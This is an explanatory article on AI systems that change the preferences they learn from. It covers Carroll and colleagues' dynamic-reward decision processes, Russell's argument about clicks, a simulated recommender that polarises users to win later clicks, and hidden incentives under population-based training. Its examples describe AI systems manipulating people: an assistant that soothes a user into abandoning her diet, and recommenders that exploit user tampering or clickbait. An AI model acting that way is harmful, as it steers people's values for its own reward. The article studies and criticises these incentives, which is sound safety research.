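# Value learners whose own actions change the preferences they are learning

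## Learning what people want while changing it

A value learner is a system that infers what people want from their behaviour or feedback and acts on what it has inferred. The most familiar kind is the recommender system, which estimates a person's tastes from clicks, purchases and viewing time, and chooses the videos, posts or products they see next. AI assistants built on large language models are also value learners, because developers train them partly on people's judgements of their answers. Designers of both usually assume that preferences stay fixed while the system learns them. Economists were already writing about changing tastes in the 1950s, but a value learner can cause the change through its own actions and then keep learning from the person it has changed.

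*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Its developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. On some days it encourages her to keep to her diet, and on others it soothes her worries about her health. She responds better to the soothing, so the assistant updates its estimate of what pleases her, soothes her more often and helps her order fast food. Alice stops worrying and is truly satisfied with a routine that might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

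Suppose an engineer sees only the log, which shows Alice ordering more fast food and giving higher ratings. Several histories could produce this log. Perhaps Alice liked fast food all along, and only the assistant's estimate of her preferences has changed. Perhaps her health recovered and she relaxed her diet, as she would have done without the assistant (a natural preference shift). Or the assistant's soothing may have changed what she wants (an induced preference shift). A system that can't tell these cases apart will record its own influence as better knowledge of Alice. More data of the same sort will not help much, because nobody observes what she would have come to want without the assistant.

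The line between discovering a preference and changing it is blurred even within one person. In the podcast interview *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans*, on Mindscape, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of durian, a pungent fruit that some people love and others cannot bear. Russell has never tried it, so he does not know which group he belongs to, and he cannot find out just by thinking about it. If he tried it and liked it, it would be unclear whether the first bite had revealed a taste he already had or created a new one.

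Carroll and colleagues use a broad notion, here called the preference state and written θ, which covers whatever in a person at a given time determines how they evaluate outcomes. It can include beliefs and moods as well as preferences in the narrow sense. They think it odd to say that someone's preferences have changed when she has just eaten breakfast and no longer wants it, or when she has learned a new fact. But current methods of learning preferences do not separate such causes, and they doubt that anyone can separate them fully. A measured "preference shift" may therefore be a change of belief.

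### Rewards, policies and feedback

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to each outcome or step, and the system tries to make the total large. A simple recommender might get 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts:

- a set S of states, the situations the system can be in
- a set A of actions
- a transition function T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
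- a reward function R(s, a, s′)

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy, π, is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy is the one with the largest expected total reward, E[Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)], summed over steps t = 0 to H − 1, where H is the number of steps that count. In reinforcement learning, a program looks for such a policy by trial and error, becoming more likely to take actions that bring higher reward.

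Nobody can write down a reward for "a helpful answer" the way a programmer can for clicks, so developers try to learn one. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Russell introduced in 1998, a program observes what a person does and, as Quanta Magazine explains, infers which reward function the person seems to be maximising. Language-model developers more often use reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare two outputs and mark the better one. Developers then fit a second model, the reward model R̂_φ, to these choices, where φ stands for its adjustable parameters. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to tune the language model until its outputs score highly on R̂_φ.

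The fitting step needs an assumption about how choices relate to rewards. The most common is the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person picks output A over output B with probability

e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B)).

The model predicts that the person picks A half the time if the two rewards are equal, and about 73% of the time if A's reward is higher by 1. It treats any inconsistency in the answers as noise around a single function R. Carroll and colleagues call this model clearly wrong as a description of people, who give feedback with biases and incomplete information. The model also can't represent a change in preferences. If someone answers half the questions before a change in θ and half after it, the procedure still fits one φ to all the answers, as if the same evaluator had given them.

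### Russell's argument about clicks

Russell brought the problem to a wide audience in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He writes that the algorithms that select content on social media typically maximise click-through, the probability that the user clicks on what appears. In a passage that Murray reproduces in *Algorithms That Change Us*, Russell argues that they do this by changing what people like rather than by showing them what they already like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." Predictable users bring in more revenue because it is easier to show them items they will click on. The passage, as quoted in the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing …*, adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in their clicks. The post calls this a bold and surprising claim.

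This can happen even if no programmer wants to radicalise anyone. A recommender's environment includes the user's mind, and the algorithm learns to modify that environment to raise its reward. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems*, quote Russell making this point as the origin of their work, and compare the situation to an observer effect, in which measuring a thing disturbs it.

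The argument has several parts, and some could be true even if others are false. One part is that a feed can change people at all. Russell told the World Economic Forum (2022) that nudging somebody hundreds of times a day for days on end can shift their beliefs, preferences and opinions a long way. This is plausible, but he gives no measurement in the interview to support it.

Russell's explanation also requires training to find and exploit these shifts. The gain from a more predictable user arrives later, so training must in some way give credit for later clicks. A rival explanation for an extreme feed is that extreme material may simply attract clicks at once, in which case a recommender would show it even if it changed nobody's views. Quanta Magazine relates that a researcher who had watched footage of Donald Trump's campaign rallies on YouTube was then offered white supremacist videos.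 The anecdote fits both explanations equally well, because it shows what the site recommended but not whether any viewer changed.

The least certain claim is that people become more predictable by becoming more extreme. Researchers have since built simulated recommenders that polarise simulated users, which shows that the mechanism is possible under the simulations' assumptions.

### Which self, and who does the changing

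Russell's remedy for badly specified goals is a value learner. Quanta Magazine lists his three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. The off-switch game best shows the appeal of this design. Robbie, a robot, can book an expensive hotel room for Harriet, do nothing, or ask her first. The room is worth between −40 and +60 to her, with all values equally likely, and doing nothing is worth 0. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, but asking is worth 18, because there is a 60% chance that she wants the room, which is then worth 30 on average, and otherwise she declines and gets 0. So a robot that maximises Harriet's payoff under uncertainty will consult her and let her switch it off.

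In this calculation, Harriet's payoff is a fixed number that Robbie does not know and learns from her answer. The reasoning changes if Robbie can alter her payoff or her answer before asking. Russell's third principle has the same weakness, since the machine may have partly caused the behaviour it is supposed to learn from.

In the Mindscape interview, Russell calls the gap between an idealised human with stable, consistent preferences and actual humans probably the hardest part of his research programme conceptually. Stability gives him the most trouble. What a person wants today for tomorrow may differ from what that person will want when tomorrow comes, and he asks which of the two selves the system should satisfy. He also asks how to make sure that a machine does not satisfy people's preferences by changing them into ones that are easier to satisfy. He answers neither question in the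 interview.

One of his ideas does bear on them. By "preferences" he means a ranking of the ways the future could unfold. According to *Can We Align AI by Having It Learn Human Preferences?*, a reader's summary of the last third of the book, he suggests imagining whole future lives as films and asking which one a person would pick. This helps to some extent, because a film of Alice's life would include the weeks in which the assistant talked her out of her diet, and she could reject the film for that reason. But Alice could choose differently between the same two films before and after the change, which again raises the question of which self's choice should count.

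Russell also suggests that machines should learn people's meta-preferences, or "preferences about what kinds of preference-change processes might be acceptable or unacceptable," as quoted in Quanta Magazine. A student may welcome a good teacher changing her taste in music but object to the same change if a feed caused it to keep her online. The suggestion focuses on how people's preferences change rather than on what they become. It does not fully solve the problem, because a system might also change people's meta-preferences.

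### A decision process in which preferences move

An ordinary MDP has only one reward function, so it cannot represent Russell's question about the two selves. Carroll and colleagues, a Berkeley group that includes Russell, therefore define a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP. It has five parts: the states S and actions A as before; a set Θ of the preference states a person could come to have; a transition function T(sₜ₊₁, θₜ₊₁ | sₜ, θₜ, aₜ); and a family of reward functions R_θ, one for each θ in Θ. The system's action helps determine the next θ as well as the next state of the world, and the same event can receive different rewards under different θ.

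R_θ is meant to be what the best available reward-learning method would output for a person in state θ. It also covers events that would happen while the person was in another state. For example, someone sober can have firm views about what others should let him do when drunk.

Carroll and colleagues argue that the problem remains if one instead uses an ordinary MDP, with θ in the state and a single reward function that depends on it. The most natural reading of such a model evaluates each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, which hides a contestable answer to the question of whose preferences count. Without that reading, the model does not settle which θ should be used to judge which step. Once somebody has chosen an answer, a DR-MDP can be rewritten as an ordinary MDP by storing the history of the interaction in the state, but the rewriting does not help make the choice.

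The model also defines the difference between natural and induced shifts exactly. Let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing. The probability distribution it produces over sequences of preference states (θ₀, θ₁, …) is the natural course of the person's preferences. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution. For Alice, this means comparing how her preferences change with the assistant to how they would have changed without it. The definition depends on the baseline, and for many systems "doing nothing" is hard to define. A feed, for example, always has to show something. In one example, Carroll and colleagues use the news that a site ranked by upvotes would show by default, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

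### Bob and the conspiracy content

Their simplest case concerns Bob, who has two possible preference states. In θ_natural, he does not want the system to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist. In θ_influenced, he is a conspiracy theorist and always wants to see them, even at times when he might no longer believe them. Bob starts in θ_natural. At every step, the system either shows him conspiracy theories, which puts him in θ_influenced, or does nothing, which returns him to θ_natural or leaves him there.

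| Action | Value to Bob in θ_natural | Value to Bob in θ_influenced | Bob's next preference state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy content | −100 | +100 | θ_influenced |
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 | θ_natural |

The payoffs for doing nothing come from a companion example in which an AI trainer nudges a tired woman to exercise. Carroll and colleagues describe the two cases as mathematically identical.

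Suppose a single version of Bob's preferences is used to evaluate three steps. Under θ_natural, never showing the content is worth 30 and always showing it is worth −300. Under θ_influenced, always showing it is worth 300 and never showing it is worth −300. No policy is best under both, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

These numbers were chosen to make a point, and the ambiguity depends on them. It would disappear if Bob the conspiracy theorist also regretted what he had been shown. Adding values across the two columns also assumes that 100 is worth the same to both Bobs, and philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons between a person's selves make sense.

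The case leaves out Bob's preferences about who he becomes, which Russell's meta-preferences were meant to capture. Bob's −100 applies to being shown the content. He might not mind reading a conspiracy theory now and then but strongly object to becoming someone who believes it, and the table has no entry for that. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the limitation and suggest an extension in which reward functions also evaluate the change from one θ to another.

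## User tampering in recommender systems

Russell argued that an algorithm trained to maximise clicks will change its users, but he did not show an algorithm learning to do this. Evans and Kasirzadeh gave an early demonstration in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021). They trained a simple recommender on simulated users, and it learned to polarise them. Evans and Kasirzadeh use the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing a user's preferences or opinions as a means to more reward later.

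The words "as a means" exclude side effects. If a feed shows certain articles only because they attract immediate clicks, any change they cause in the user's politics is an induced preference shift but not tampering.

### Causal influence diagrams

Evans and Kasirzadeh make the distinction precise with causal influence diagrams, which picture a decision problem as a network of causes and effects. They take the method from Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*. Every variable in the problem is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that one variable directly affects the other. The arrows never form a loop. The diagrams have three kinds of node:

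- decision nodes (squares), for the system's choices
- utility nodes (diamonds), for the quantities the system maximises
- structure nodes (circles), for everything else

An arrow into a decision node has a special meaning: it shows what information the system has when it chooses.

One of the examples in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect clicks directly, because some posts are more appealing than others. They also affect the user's opinions, which affect clicks. The designers want the system to get clicks by choosing appealing posts and to leave the user's opinions alone.

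An instrumental control incentive exists on a variable X if controlling X is a way for the system to gain utility. Formally, it exists if, for every optimal policy π* and some alternative decision d,

E_π*[U_(X_d) | pa] ≠ E_π*[U | pa].

Here pa is what the system observes before it decides, and U is its total utility. U_(X_d) is the utility the system would get if it followed π* but X had the value it would take under decision d.

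Suppose political posts make a user angry and apolitical posts leave her calm. She clicks on a political post with probability 0.6 when angry and 0.3 when calm, and on an apolitical post with probability 0.4. The political post is the best choice, with 0.6 expected clicks. If she saw the same post but had the opinions she would have had after an apolitical one, she would be calm, and the expected clicks would drop to 0.3. Half of the post's value therefore comes through its effect on her opinions, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on them. If she clicked on political posts with probability 0.6 in both moods, there would be no such incentive, even though the best policy would still make her angry.

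Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision to X and from X to a utility node. A diagram admits an incentive if some set of numbers consistent with its arrows would produce it. The incentive is therefore impossible without such a path. Even with one, it may not exist, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be. The proof covers only problems with a single decision. A recommender makes many, although choosing its whole policy in advance can count as one.

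### The path through the user's opinions

Evans and Kasirzadeh start from a Markov decision process in which each action recommends an article and the reward depends on the user's visible reactions, such as clicks or likes. The state must include a record of how users responded to recent recommendations, for example the number of clicks in each category over the past hour, six hours and day. Without this record, the system could not learn how one recommendation affects the success of later ones.

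They then argue that this record omits the user's preferences, opinions and interests. Suppose two students join a platform and click on the same three articles about student politics. One cares about politics, while the other clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The system's records of the two are identical, but the first student is more likely to click on a recommended article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs a hidden node for the user's preference state, θ, which the system never observes directly.

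Two arrows connect θ to the rest of the diagram. What people read can change their interests, so an arrow runs from each recommendation to the next θ. Their interests affect what they click on, so another arrow runs from θ to the next recorded state. Together they create this path:

recommendation Aₜ → preference state θₜ₊₁ → recorded clicks Sₜ₊₂ → reward Rₜ₊₁

The reward Rₜ₊₁ has the earlier index because the model calculates it by comparing the records at t + 1 and t + 2. The designers want the system to use a shorter path, Aₜ → Sₜ₊₁ → Rₜ, in which an article earns a reward because the user clicks on it.

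Evans and Kasirzadeh think that no practical redesign of the state would remove the longer path, because a system that plans ahead needs a record of users' reactions. In their view, the need for this record also rules out fixes designed for reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that scores it, because those fixes require that the hidden variable not feed directly into the next state. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) instead changes the objective so that effects through a sensitive variable no longer count.

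### Learnable and exploited tampering

Evans and Kasirzadeh define user tampering as learnable for a recommender if and only if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ at some step. Under their definition, an instrumental goal requires both an instrumental control incentive and a particular change in θ that would raise the expected reward. In their words, the system needs both the ability and a reason to affect the user.

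The other definition concerns what the recommender learned. Let π be its policy after training, and let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on the next θ. The recommender exploits user tampering if and only if π and π′ choose different actions in at least one state.

A recommender may not learn to tamper even when tampering is learnable. The strategy may require a long run of unpopular recommendations before it increases reward, and the algorithm might never try such a run during training. It might also settle on a policy that is good enough but not the best. A path in the diagram therefore doesn't establish that training will produce tampering, so the paper also includes a simulation.

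The definition of exploitation is broader than its name suggests. A recommender might avoid a depressing article because it would put the user off reading news altogether. The recommender would show the article if articles had no such effect, so it counts as exploiting user tampering even though it leaves the user's interests unchanged. Training also involves chance, so two runs of the same algorithm can produce different policies for reasons unrelated to influence.

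### The simulation

The simulated recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user. Each time, it picks a post from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. It receives a reward of 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise, and it discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.999 per step. The state consists of six counts: how many posts from each source the user has seen, and how many of those the user has clicked on.

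In this model, θ is a set of three probabilities, one for clicking on a post from each source. Evans and Kasirzadeh created five users with these starting values:

| User | Left-wing post | Centrist post | Right-wing post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

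Users change according to a single rule. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing post, the user's probability of clicking on left-wing posts is multiplied by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, which averages 1.055. When a right-wing user sees a left-wing post, their probability of clicking on right-wing posts rises in the same way. The centrist never changes. Evans and Kasirzadeh found it unrealistic that anyone would click on every post from their own side, so they capped the probabilities at 0.75, a limit they call arbitrary.

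They trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the new state and the maximum is over the next actions a′. Value can therefore pass backwards from later clicks to the earlier recommendations that made them more likely. Each training episode used one of the five users, selected at random.

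Large platforms would more likely use deep Q-learning, which estimates Q with a neural network. Evans and Kasirzadeh chose the simpler version because it provably converges towards the best policy, whereas a deep network might have settled on a harmless one. But the proof holds only if the state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The example of the two students shows that this state leaves out something relevant, so it is unclear whether the guarantee applies here.

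### What the recommender learned

Evans and Kasirzadeh then ran the trained recommender for 10,000 episodes with each user. With the two left-wing users, it showed centrist and left-wing posts for roughly the first quarter of an episode, and the user's reactions indicated which kind of user this was. For roughly the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing posts, although the user rarely clicked on them. For the second half, it showed mostly left-wing posts, which the user now clicked on more often. With right-wing users, it did the same with the sides reversed.

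The centrist, whose preferences the recommender cannot change under this rule, was the exception and saw posts roughly in proportion to those preferences. This case is a partial control, because the long run of unpopular posts appeared only where it could raise later clicks. Evans and Kasirzadeh also tested the recommender on users who were not in its training, including one who clicked on left-wing posts with probability 0.5 and on the others with probability 0.05, and the same three phases appeared. Retraining the recommender several times produced much the same policy.

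They compared the trained recommender's reward with that of two others. One always chose posts at random. The other, which they call a crude baseline, chose at random for the first third of the episode, then always picked the source with the highest click rate so far. The baseline earned a similar reward to the trained recommender.

Tampering gained so little because the trained recommender had to identify the user first, as a calculation with the model's numbers shows. If the recommender had been told at the start that it had the strong-left user, showing 30 left-wing posts would bring an average of 12 clicks. Showing ten right-wing posts first would bring only about one click, but it would raise the probability of a click on a left-wing post to about 0.68. The next 20 posts, all left-wing, would then bring about 13.6 clicks, for a total of 14.6. A recommender that has to identify the user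 might show an even mix of left-wing and centrist posts for a quarter of the episode, right-wing posts for another quarter and left-wing posts for the rest. It would then average only about 11.6 clicks, while the baseline would average about 11.7 if it always settles on the left-wing source.

Evans and Kasirzadeh find the similar rewards worrying because the algorithm repeatedly learned the tampering policy even though a safer one earned nearly as much reward. But the result also suggests that a platform could give up this kind of tampering with little loss of reward, at least in a model this small.

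Under this rule, a random feed would polarise a left-wing user at least as much as the learned strategy does. The random feed shows the user about ten right-wing posts out of 30, while the learned strategy concentrates seven or eight in its second phase. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a random recommender as a stand-in for natural preference shifts. Against that baseline, the learned strategy's effect on users' final opinions might look unremarkable. The learned strategy differs in its timing, since it shows the opposing posts early and uses the rest of the episode to collect clicks.

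### Does showing people the other side polarise them?

The simulation shows what an optimiser does if seeing posts from the opposing side makes people click more on posts from their own. Evans and Kasirzadeh wrote this effect into the model, so the simulation cannot show that it exists. They describe the rule as a significant simplification of recent research on social media.

That research includes *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization* (Bail, Argyle and colleagues, 2018), a field experiment in which participants followed a Twitter bot that shared 24 messages a day from political figures on the other side. After a month, conservatives had become more polarised, but liberals had not. In the simulation, the effect is the same on both sides, and a single post produces some of it.

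Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022), in *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, designed an experiment in which a backlash should have been especially likely. They offered liberals an incentive to read articles on Breitbart, The American Spectator and The Blaze, and conservatives an incentive to read Mother Jones, Democracy Now and The Nation. Participants read one political article every other day for 12 days, and a control group did nothing extra. In the final survey, 784 respondents answered 15 questions about the economy, climate change, immigration, guns and Donald Trump's presidency.

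Their views did not become more extreme on any of the five issues. Those who followed the instructions most closely moderated their views on guns. People with strong political identities did not polarise either, although theory suggests they would be the most likely to. Some participants became slightly more hostile to people who disagreed with them on particular issues, but this effect disappeared when Casas and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. For five of the six sites, most of the participants' written reactions were neutral or positive.

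Under the simulation's rule, six opposing articles would raise someone's probability of clicking on their own side's posts by about 38%. The comparison is imperfect because Casas and colleagues measured attitudes, and a person could click more often on familiar sources without changing their views. Still, the rule models political polarisation, and the experiment found none at a similar level of exposure. Other field experiments also conflict with Bail and colleagues' findings. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* cites one on Facebook in which news from the other side made people less hostile to their opponents.

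This matters for Evans and Kasirzadeh's broader conclusion that a media recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly commercially unviable. They reason that platforms will always reward engagement and that planning ahead requires a record of users' reactions. The path through θ therefore exists, and from this they infer that tampering is learnable. But by their own definition, tampering is learnable only if some change in the user would raise the expected reward, and the path alone does not establish this.

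The missing premise is easier to accept in the paper's other examples. A recommender might show someone basketball posts and then an advert in which a player drinks a certain brand after a game. Or it might turn a user into a fan of a singer whose posts attract unusually high engagement. Both cases involve no political backlash and require only the more modest assumption that exposure to a subject can create an interest in it. But many people would not mind becoming interested in basketball, so these examples are less useful for showing harm.

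### Simulations since then

Later simulations have used other rules for how users change, and the results depend heavily on the rule. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) uses a fixed number between 0 and 1 to set how strongly recommended content influences a user's opinion. The population ends up polarised, and the paper suggests occasionally showing people content that differs from their current opinion as a remedy. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's model, by contrast, showing left-wing and right-wing users content from the opposite side polarises them.

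*Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates a large population whose opinions change as they engage with recommended content. Many of the content stances tested had little effect on opinions, and some starting distributions of opinion were more prone to polarisation than others. A recommender may therefore have few effective ways to change people's opinions, even in a model that assumes content can change them. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) makes the general point that simulations of recommenders rely on assumptions that may not hold outside the simulation.

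Researchers have also simulated users with language models. In *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026), simulated users in networks of 100 became more polarised when a recommender added content from beyond their immediate neighbours. The increase ranged from 0.05 to 0.12 on the measure used, averaged over ten runs. But the recommenders also gave users more content at each step, and the differences shrank when users received equal amounts. The experiment tests the effects of recommendation in general, not whether a recommender learns to tamper.

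The closest follow-up is the 2022 paper by Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, which takes its model of preference change from earlier research. It compares a recommender trained by reinforcement learning for long-term engagement with a myopic one, which considers only the user's immediate response. The long-term recommender drove users' preferences towards a single spot and scored 35% worse than the myopic one on the paper's measure of unwanted shifts. The myopic recommender pushed preferences towards the same spot, but less strongly. Because it gives no weight to later reward, it cannot be changing users in order to get more of that reward, so a shift in users' preferences alone does not show that a recommender is tampering with them. These users were also simulated, and the paper notes that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

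## How training objectives and horizons create the incentive to influence

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues compared two recommenders that differed in their optimisation horizon, H, the number of future steps a system takes into account. Even the myopic one, with a horizon of one step, shifted users' preferences, so a short horizon is not a complete safeguard. The effect of the horizon also depends on what the system maximises, and in particular on which version of the person's preferences it uses to score outcomes.

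Carroll and colleagues address both questions in the 2024 paper that introduced the DR-MDP. They say an influence incentive exists when every policy that is best by the system's objective makes the person's preferences develop differently than they naturally would. Unlike an instrumental control incentive, an influence incentive exists even if the best policies change the person only as a side effect.

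### Bob's case under real-time reward

One natural objective scores each step by the preferences that the person holds at that step. Carroll and colleagues call it real-time reward:

U_RT = Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to H − 1.

A recommender trained with reinforcement learning to maximise clicks has roughly this objective, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

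In Bob's case, the first conspiracy theory costs 100 and changes his preferences, so that each later one earns 100. Over H steps, showing them constantly therefore earns

−100 + 100(H − 1) = 100(H − 2).

Influence loses 100 over a horizon of one step, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three. If doing nothing earns 0, influence first becomes the better choice at three steps. The threshold is the same if doing nothing earns 10 per step, since over three steps influence earns 100 and inaction earns 30. Over ten steps, influence earns 800 and inaction earns 100.

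Bob's objection has little effect because it counts at only one step, after which the influenced Bob does the scoring. A defender of real-time reward might reply that the numbers are wrong, because if Bob really dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, his −100 should grow with the time he would spend as one. Carroll and colleagues answer that the influenced Bob could then raise his own numbers, and the original Bob could raise his again, without end. But a designer does not have to let the two Bobs keep raising their numbers. The model leaves out Bob's dread, which is a preference about who he becomes.

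Real-time reward can even favour a change that the person opposes both before and after it happens. In another of the paper's examples, a person at first values inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After the change, she values them at 25 and 20, so she prefers inaction in both states. Over ten steps, doing nothing earns 50, while influencing her for nine steps and then doing nothing earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The second policy scores higher only because she gives higher numbers to everything after the change. Someone who thinks the numbers measure the same thing in both states might accept this result. Carroll and colleagues would respect her judgement, which she holds in both states, that inaction is better.

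### The theorem on long horizons

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for a class of problems they call 2-reward DR-MDPs. The person starts in preference state θ_A and moves permanently to θ_B if the system influences them. The system can cause this change only by taking a particular action in a particular reachable state. The problems are deterministic and have finitely many states and actions.

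The theorem compares average rewards per step in the very long run:

r̄(π, s, θ) = lim (h → ∞) U_RT(h) / h,

where U_RT(h) is the real-time reward from following policy π for h steps, starting in state s with preferences θ. Let s₀ be the starting state, s′ the state just after the influence, and Π_A the set of policies that never cause the change. Suppose that, for some policy π and some positive number ε,

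r̄(π, s′, θ_B) − max r̄(π_A, s₀, θ_A) > ε,

where the maximum is over all π_A in Π_A. Then real-time reward creates an influence incentive once H is large enough. In other words, if the changed person can bring in more reward per step than the unchanged person ever could, a system with a long enough horizon does best by changing them.

The proof works because the loss from influencing someone is fixed, while the gain grows with every further step. If a site loses 50 clicks by changing someone's taste and then gains one extra click for every ten recommendations, it recovers the loss after 500 recommendations. A larger loss would only delay that point.

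The theorem assumes, but does not show, that real people bring in more reward once a system has changed them. Russell's claim that predictable users click more would support this assumption, but it needs its own evidence. The theorem also makes the strong assumption that nobody changes back. Even Bob violates it, because he returns to his original preferences when the system does nothing, although the same arithmetic happens to apply to him. Finally, the theorem is about the best policy, which training might never find.

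### Three effects of a longer horizon

Some earlier researchers recommended short horizons to avoid influence, while others described influence that arises even with a one-step horizon or suggested that a longer horizon could remove it. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. Teaching someone a complex concept or gradually changing what they value may take many steps. If the influence takes N steps, a system with a horizon shorter than N cannot complete it during training, so it cannot learn whether the influence increases reward.

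A longer horizon also makes slow influence worthwhile. While a system is changing a person, it gives up reward it could have earned by serving their present preferences. In Bob's case, the system can change him in one step but needs three steps to gain more reward than it gives up.

The remaining effect is that a longer horizon can weaken the incentive to influence, because the objective then includes later losses of reward that the influence causes. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait. A misleading headline attracts more clicks than ordinary news, but it leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, so later reward falls.

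Suppose a trusting user clicks on clickbait with probability 0.6 and on ordinary news with probability 0.4. After one piece of clickbait, she loses trust and clicks on anything with probability 0.1. A recommender that maximizes expected clicks over one step picks the clickbait. Over ten steps, it gets 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.5 clicks on average, whereas showing only news would have brought 4. A recommender that maximizes expected clicks over two steps picks news first, because starting with clickbait brings 0.7 clicks on average and starting with news brings at least 0.8.

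The one-step recommender changes the user even though it loses by her disillusionment. By the definition above, this is still an influence incentive, because the only optimal policy at that horizon shows her clickbait. A recommender that plans for exactly ten steps also does best to show clickbait at the tenth, because its plan includes no later step at which her disillusionment would count against it. A recommender that always looks at least two steps beyond the present one avoids this problem.

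Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that the idea worked in tests. But they warn that the same change could reward other kinds of influence. Encouraging a viewer to form an addictive habit takes time, so a system with a long horizon might learn to do it, while a one-step system can't. They present this as a hypothetical risk, and nobody has established whether recommenders on real platforms learn such strategies.

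The incentive can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In one constructed example, a system must choose at the start whether to influence a person at every step or do nothing throughout. Doing nothing earns 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by 1 each step. Over five steps, influence earns 4 in total and inaction earns 5, but over six steps, influence earns 10 and inaction earns 6. Influence remains better up to a horizon of 15 steps, and inaction is better from 16 steps onward. An engineer who tested this system at horizons of 5 and 20 steps would find no incentive to influence at either and could miss the range in between.

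### Systems that only seem short-sighted

A system's real horizon can be hard to determine, because a system that looks myopic, making one choice at a time, can still learn to optimize a whole sequence of choices. In 2016, YouTube's recommender chose each video by its predicted effect on how long the viewer would watch in that session. Session length also depends on the videos recommended later, so when engineers retrain the prediction model on data from the latest version of the recommender, the new predictions reflect that version's later choices. Choosing videos by these predictions improves the recommender again. Carroll and colleagues prove that this loop is equivalent to a standard reinforcement learning procedure, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. If the prediction errors are small enough, the loop converges on the policy that is best for the whole session.

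*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied another way a long horizon can be introduced unnoticed. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives. A news recommender can cause it by changing what its users like or by driving some of them away. Either can make the remaining clicks easier to predict, but driving users away need not change anyone's preferences.

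Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden from a learner if no amount of training would make the learner pick up the rewarded behaviour more often than chance. Many algorithms hide the incentive to change their own data because they never connect a present choice with its later effects. Developers may not know that the incentive exists or that this feature of the algorithm hides it. An apparently harmless change to the training procedure could then reveal the incentive to the learner, even if the reward stays the same.

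The change tested was population-based training, in which many copies of a learner train in parallel. At regular intervals, an outer loop ranks the copies by performance, replaces the worst 20% with duplicates of copies from the top 20%, and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Even if each copy learns only from immediate reward, the outer loop can select copies that have benefited from their own earlier behaviour.

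### The tests for hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues designed two tests simple enough that a learner would almost certainly exploit the incentive if the algorithm revealed it. In one, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so the most accurate prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying at the next step and becomes easy to predict. A learner fails the test if it sacrifices accuracy on the second number to make the first easier to predict.

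The other test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action. It does not observe that action. Its rewards are as follows:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more than cooperating at the present step, but it lowers the next reward by 1. The designers tell the agent to maximise only the present reward, so it passes the test by defecting. Cooperating fails the test because it means the agent is giving up present reward to improve its future circumstances.

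The basic learners almost always passed both tests. With population-based training, large populations often failed. Failures were more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner. They were also more common with more frequent selection, which gives the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

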